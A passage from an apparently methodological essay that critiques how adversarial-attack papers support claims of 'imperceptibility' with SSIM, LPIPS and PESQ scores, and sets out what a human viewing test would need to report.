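Current papers also report conflicting scores. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attack detectors that rebuild a picture with an image generator's software and measure how closely the copy matches the original. They list among their contributions that the attacks remain "imperceptible to human observers". As evidence, they compare the attacks' SSIM and LPIPS scores with those for ordinary damage such as blur and compression.

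*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for attacks on models that answer questions about pictures. The table lists its results alongside those of the two papers on detectors.

| Source | L∞ limit | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demchenko and colleagues, first attack | 3 levels | about 0.96 | about 0.24 |
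| Demchenko and colleagues, second attack | 3 levels | about 0.96 | about 0.38 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 8 levels | 0.892 | 0.067 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 8 levels | 0.85 | 0.09 |

The attacks in the first two rows changed the pictures least according to SSIM but most according to LPIPS. Different pictures, sizes and versions of LPIPS may explain part of this. Demchenko and colleagues used only the second layer of the LPIPS network in the detectors and don't say whether they did the same when they checked picture quality.

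The attacks may also have inflated LPIPS. The second one maximises the LPIPS distance between the altered picture and its rebuilt copy, so it tends to produce noise that the LPIPS network responds to strongly. That could also raise the LPIPS distance from the original by more than the visible change warrants. If so, SSIM may be the better guide for these pictures. But a change limited to 3 levels can still be visible, since viewers in the preprint by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed some L∞ attacks even at 2 levels.

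Demchenko and colleagues use LPIPS inconsistently. They conclude that the second attack is more apparent than the first because its LPIPS is higher, although SSIM is about the same for both. But they also note that JPEG compression has a low LPIPS "despite introducing significant artifacts", so there they relied on what they saw rather than on the score. If LPIPS can be low when JPEG damage is visible, it may also be a poor measure of how visible the two attacks are. Showing viewers the compressed pictures and both sets of attacked ones would have tested these judgements.

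### Arguments from colour

Some claims of imperceptibility rest on a general fact about vision. In *Anti-I2V*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) alter photographs to make them harder to use for generating fake videos. They work partly in the L\*a\*b\* colour space, which separates lightness (L\*) from two colour channels, green to red (a\*) and blue to yellow (b\*). As background on this colour space, they write that changes to the colour channels are less perceptible to people because brightness stays the same.

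The argument is plausible for faint, fine-grained changes, because people see fine detail in brightness better than in colour. It is less convincing for larger changes, since people easily spotted the recoloured pictures in *SCOOTER* even without seeing the originals.

The argument also covers only part of the method. After changing the two colour channels, Vu and colleagues convert the picture back to red, green and blue and alter its coarse patterns in all three. That step can change brightness, so the argument may not apply to every change in the finished picture.

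Researchers could use the same argument to excuse a low SSIM score, by saying it penalises colour changes that people hardly see. That might be right for a version of SSIM that includes colour, but a version that converts pictures to grey could miss those changes altogether. Testing the argument would require viewers to compare colour changes with brightness changes of the same size, and then judge the finished pictures.

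### PESQ and spectrograms

A middling PESQ score is weak support for a claim of imperceptibility. In the study of attacks on UTMOS, listeners rated attacked recordings well below the originals, even when the attacked recordings had an average PESQ above 3. If an audio paper reports a PESQ of 3.0, listeners would probably hear some damage, unless the paper's own listening test shows otherwise. Saying that the noise may be faintly audible is better than calling it imperceptible, but calling it faint also requires evidence from listeners.

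LPIPS is also hard to interpret when it is computed on spectrograms, pictures that show a sound's energy at each time and frequency, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to people's judgements of photographic patches, not sounds. The distance can change with the spectrogram's colours, its size in pixels and the range of loudness it shows, none of which affects what anyone hears. A low distance shows that two spectrograms are similar to an image network, but it must be checked against listeners' judgements before it can support a claim about hearing.

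### Claims that stay within the evidence

Eddoubi and colleagues explain that a lower LPIPS supports a claim of lower measured distortion, but not one that people can't see the change. They explicitly decline to call their own changes imperceptible, and describe the two higher limits as worst cases with clearly measurable changes to the pictures. (They do use "imperceptible" in their introduction, about attacks in general.)

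Khanmohammadi and colleagues compute the same scores for two harmless operations to give readers a sense of scale. They state that they use AlexNet for LPIPS, and they compute SSIM separately for each colour channel.

| Change to the picture | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, average | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| JPEG at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

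The paper describes the attack as small but not strictly imperceptible, and makes "no claim of invisibility". It also reports the worst scores in each group of pictures. The highest LPIPS was 0.385, nearly six times the average, so the average alone doesn't show how much some pictures changed.

The JPEG comparison is useful because many people know roughly what a high-quality JPEG looks like, and the attack scored worse than the JPEG on both metrics. The crop is a weaker reference because SSIM heavily penalises even slight shifts, so the attack's better SSIM is only weak evidence that people would notice it less than the crop.

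Khanmohammadi and colleagues add that the attack is perceptible on close inspection in a minority of pictures. They don't describe a viewing test to support this, and the detection rates at 8 levels in Laidlaw and colleagues' preprint suggest that the true share may be higher.

### Nine scores instead of one

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* reports nine quality scores, which makes it harder to pick one favourable number, but the scores are not independent evidence.

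If nine metrics each predicted MOS with a typical error of 0.4 points and their errors were unrelated, averaging the predictions would reduce the typical error to 0.13. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.7, averaging would reduce the typical error only to 0.34. Metrics that compare the same pixels or use similar image networks could easily have errors this strongly correlated.

Extra scores are more useful for finding problem images. When SSIM and LPIPS disagree as much as they do for the attacks on AI-image detectors, researchers should check those pictures first and include them in a viewing test. Agreement between the scores is weaker evidence that an image is fine, particularly if the attack optimised one of them.

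### Rewriting a claim

Suppose the authors of a paper that includes no viewing test write:

> The perturbations are imperceptible to humans, with an SSIM of 0.97 and an LPIPS of 0.04.

With the same (invented) results, they could write:

> We altered 1,000 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, changing each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255. SSIM averaged 0.97, with a minimum of 0.88 (11-pixel Gaussian window, brightness only). LPIPS averaged 0.04, with a maximum of 0.19 (AlexNet, standard learned weights). When we instead compressed the same photographs as JPEGs at quality 95, SSIM averaged 0.97 and LPIPS averaged 0.01. We did not test whether people notice the changes.

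This version is longer, but other researchers can reproduce the scores. Readers can also see that the attack matches JPEG on one metric and does worse on the other, and that some pictures changed much more than the average.

If the authors want to keep the word "imperceptible", they need to test people and report:

- **The comparison.** Did people have the original? How long could they look or listen, on what equipment, and could they zoom in or replay?
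- **The question.** Did people report any difference, rate the quality or name the content? Did they know that some files had been altered?
- **The files.** How did the researchers choose them, at what attack strength, and did they leave out failed attacks or pictures that looked bad?
- **The people.** How many took part, how many answers did each file get, and whom did the researchers exclude? If none of 30 independent answers reports a change, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.
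- **False alarms.** How often did the same people report a change in unaltered files mixed in with the altered ones?
- **The margin.** How large a gap between those two rates did the researchers decide to tolerate before the test, and does the confidence interval stay below it?
- **The worst cases.** Which files did people notice most often?

A claim with these details might read:

> Forty viewers each judged 50 altered and 50 identical pairs, side by side on their own monitors, with no time limit. We drew the 50 photographs at random from all 1,000 and excluded no viewers. Viewers knew that some pairs differed, and reported a difference in 12% of altered pairs and 9% of identical ones. The 90% confidence interval for the gap, allowing for variation between viewers and photographs, was 0 to 6 percentage points, within the 10-point margin we had set beforehand. For one photograph of a clear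 sky, 12 of the 40 viewers reported a difference.

These invented results would support a claim that the changes are hard to notice on average under those conditions, but not a claim that the change to the sky photograph is imperceptible.
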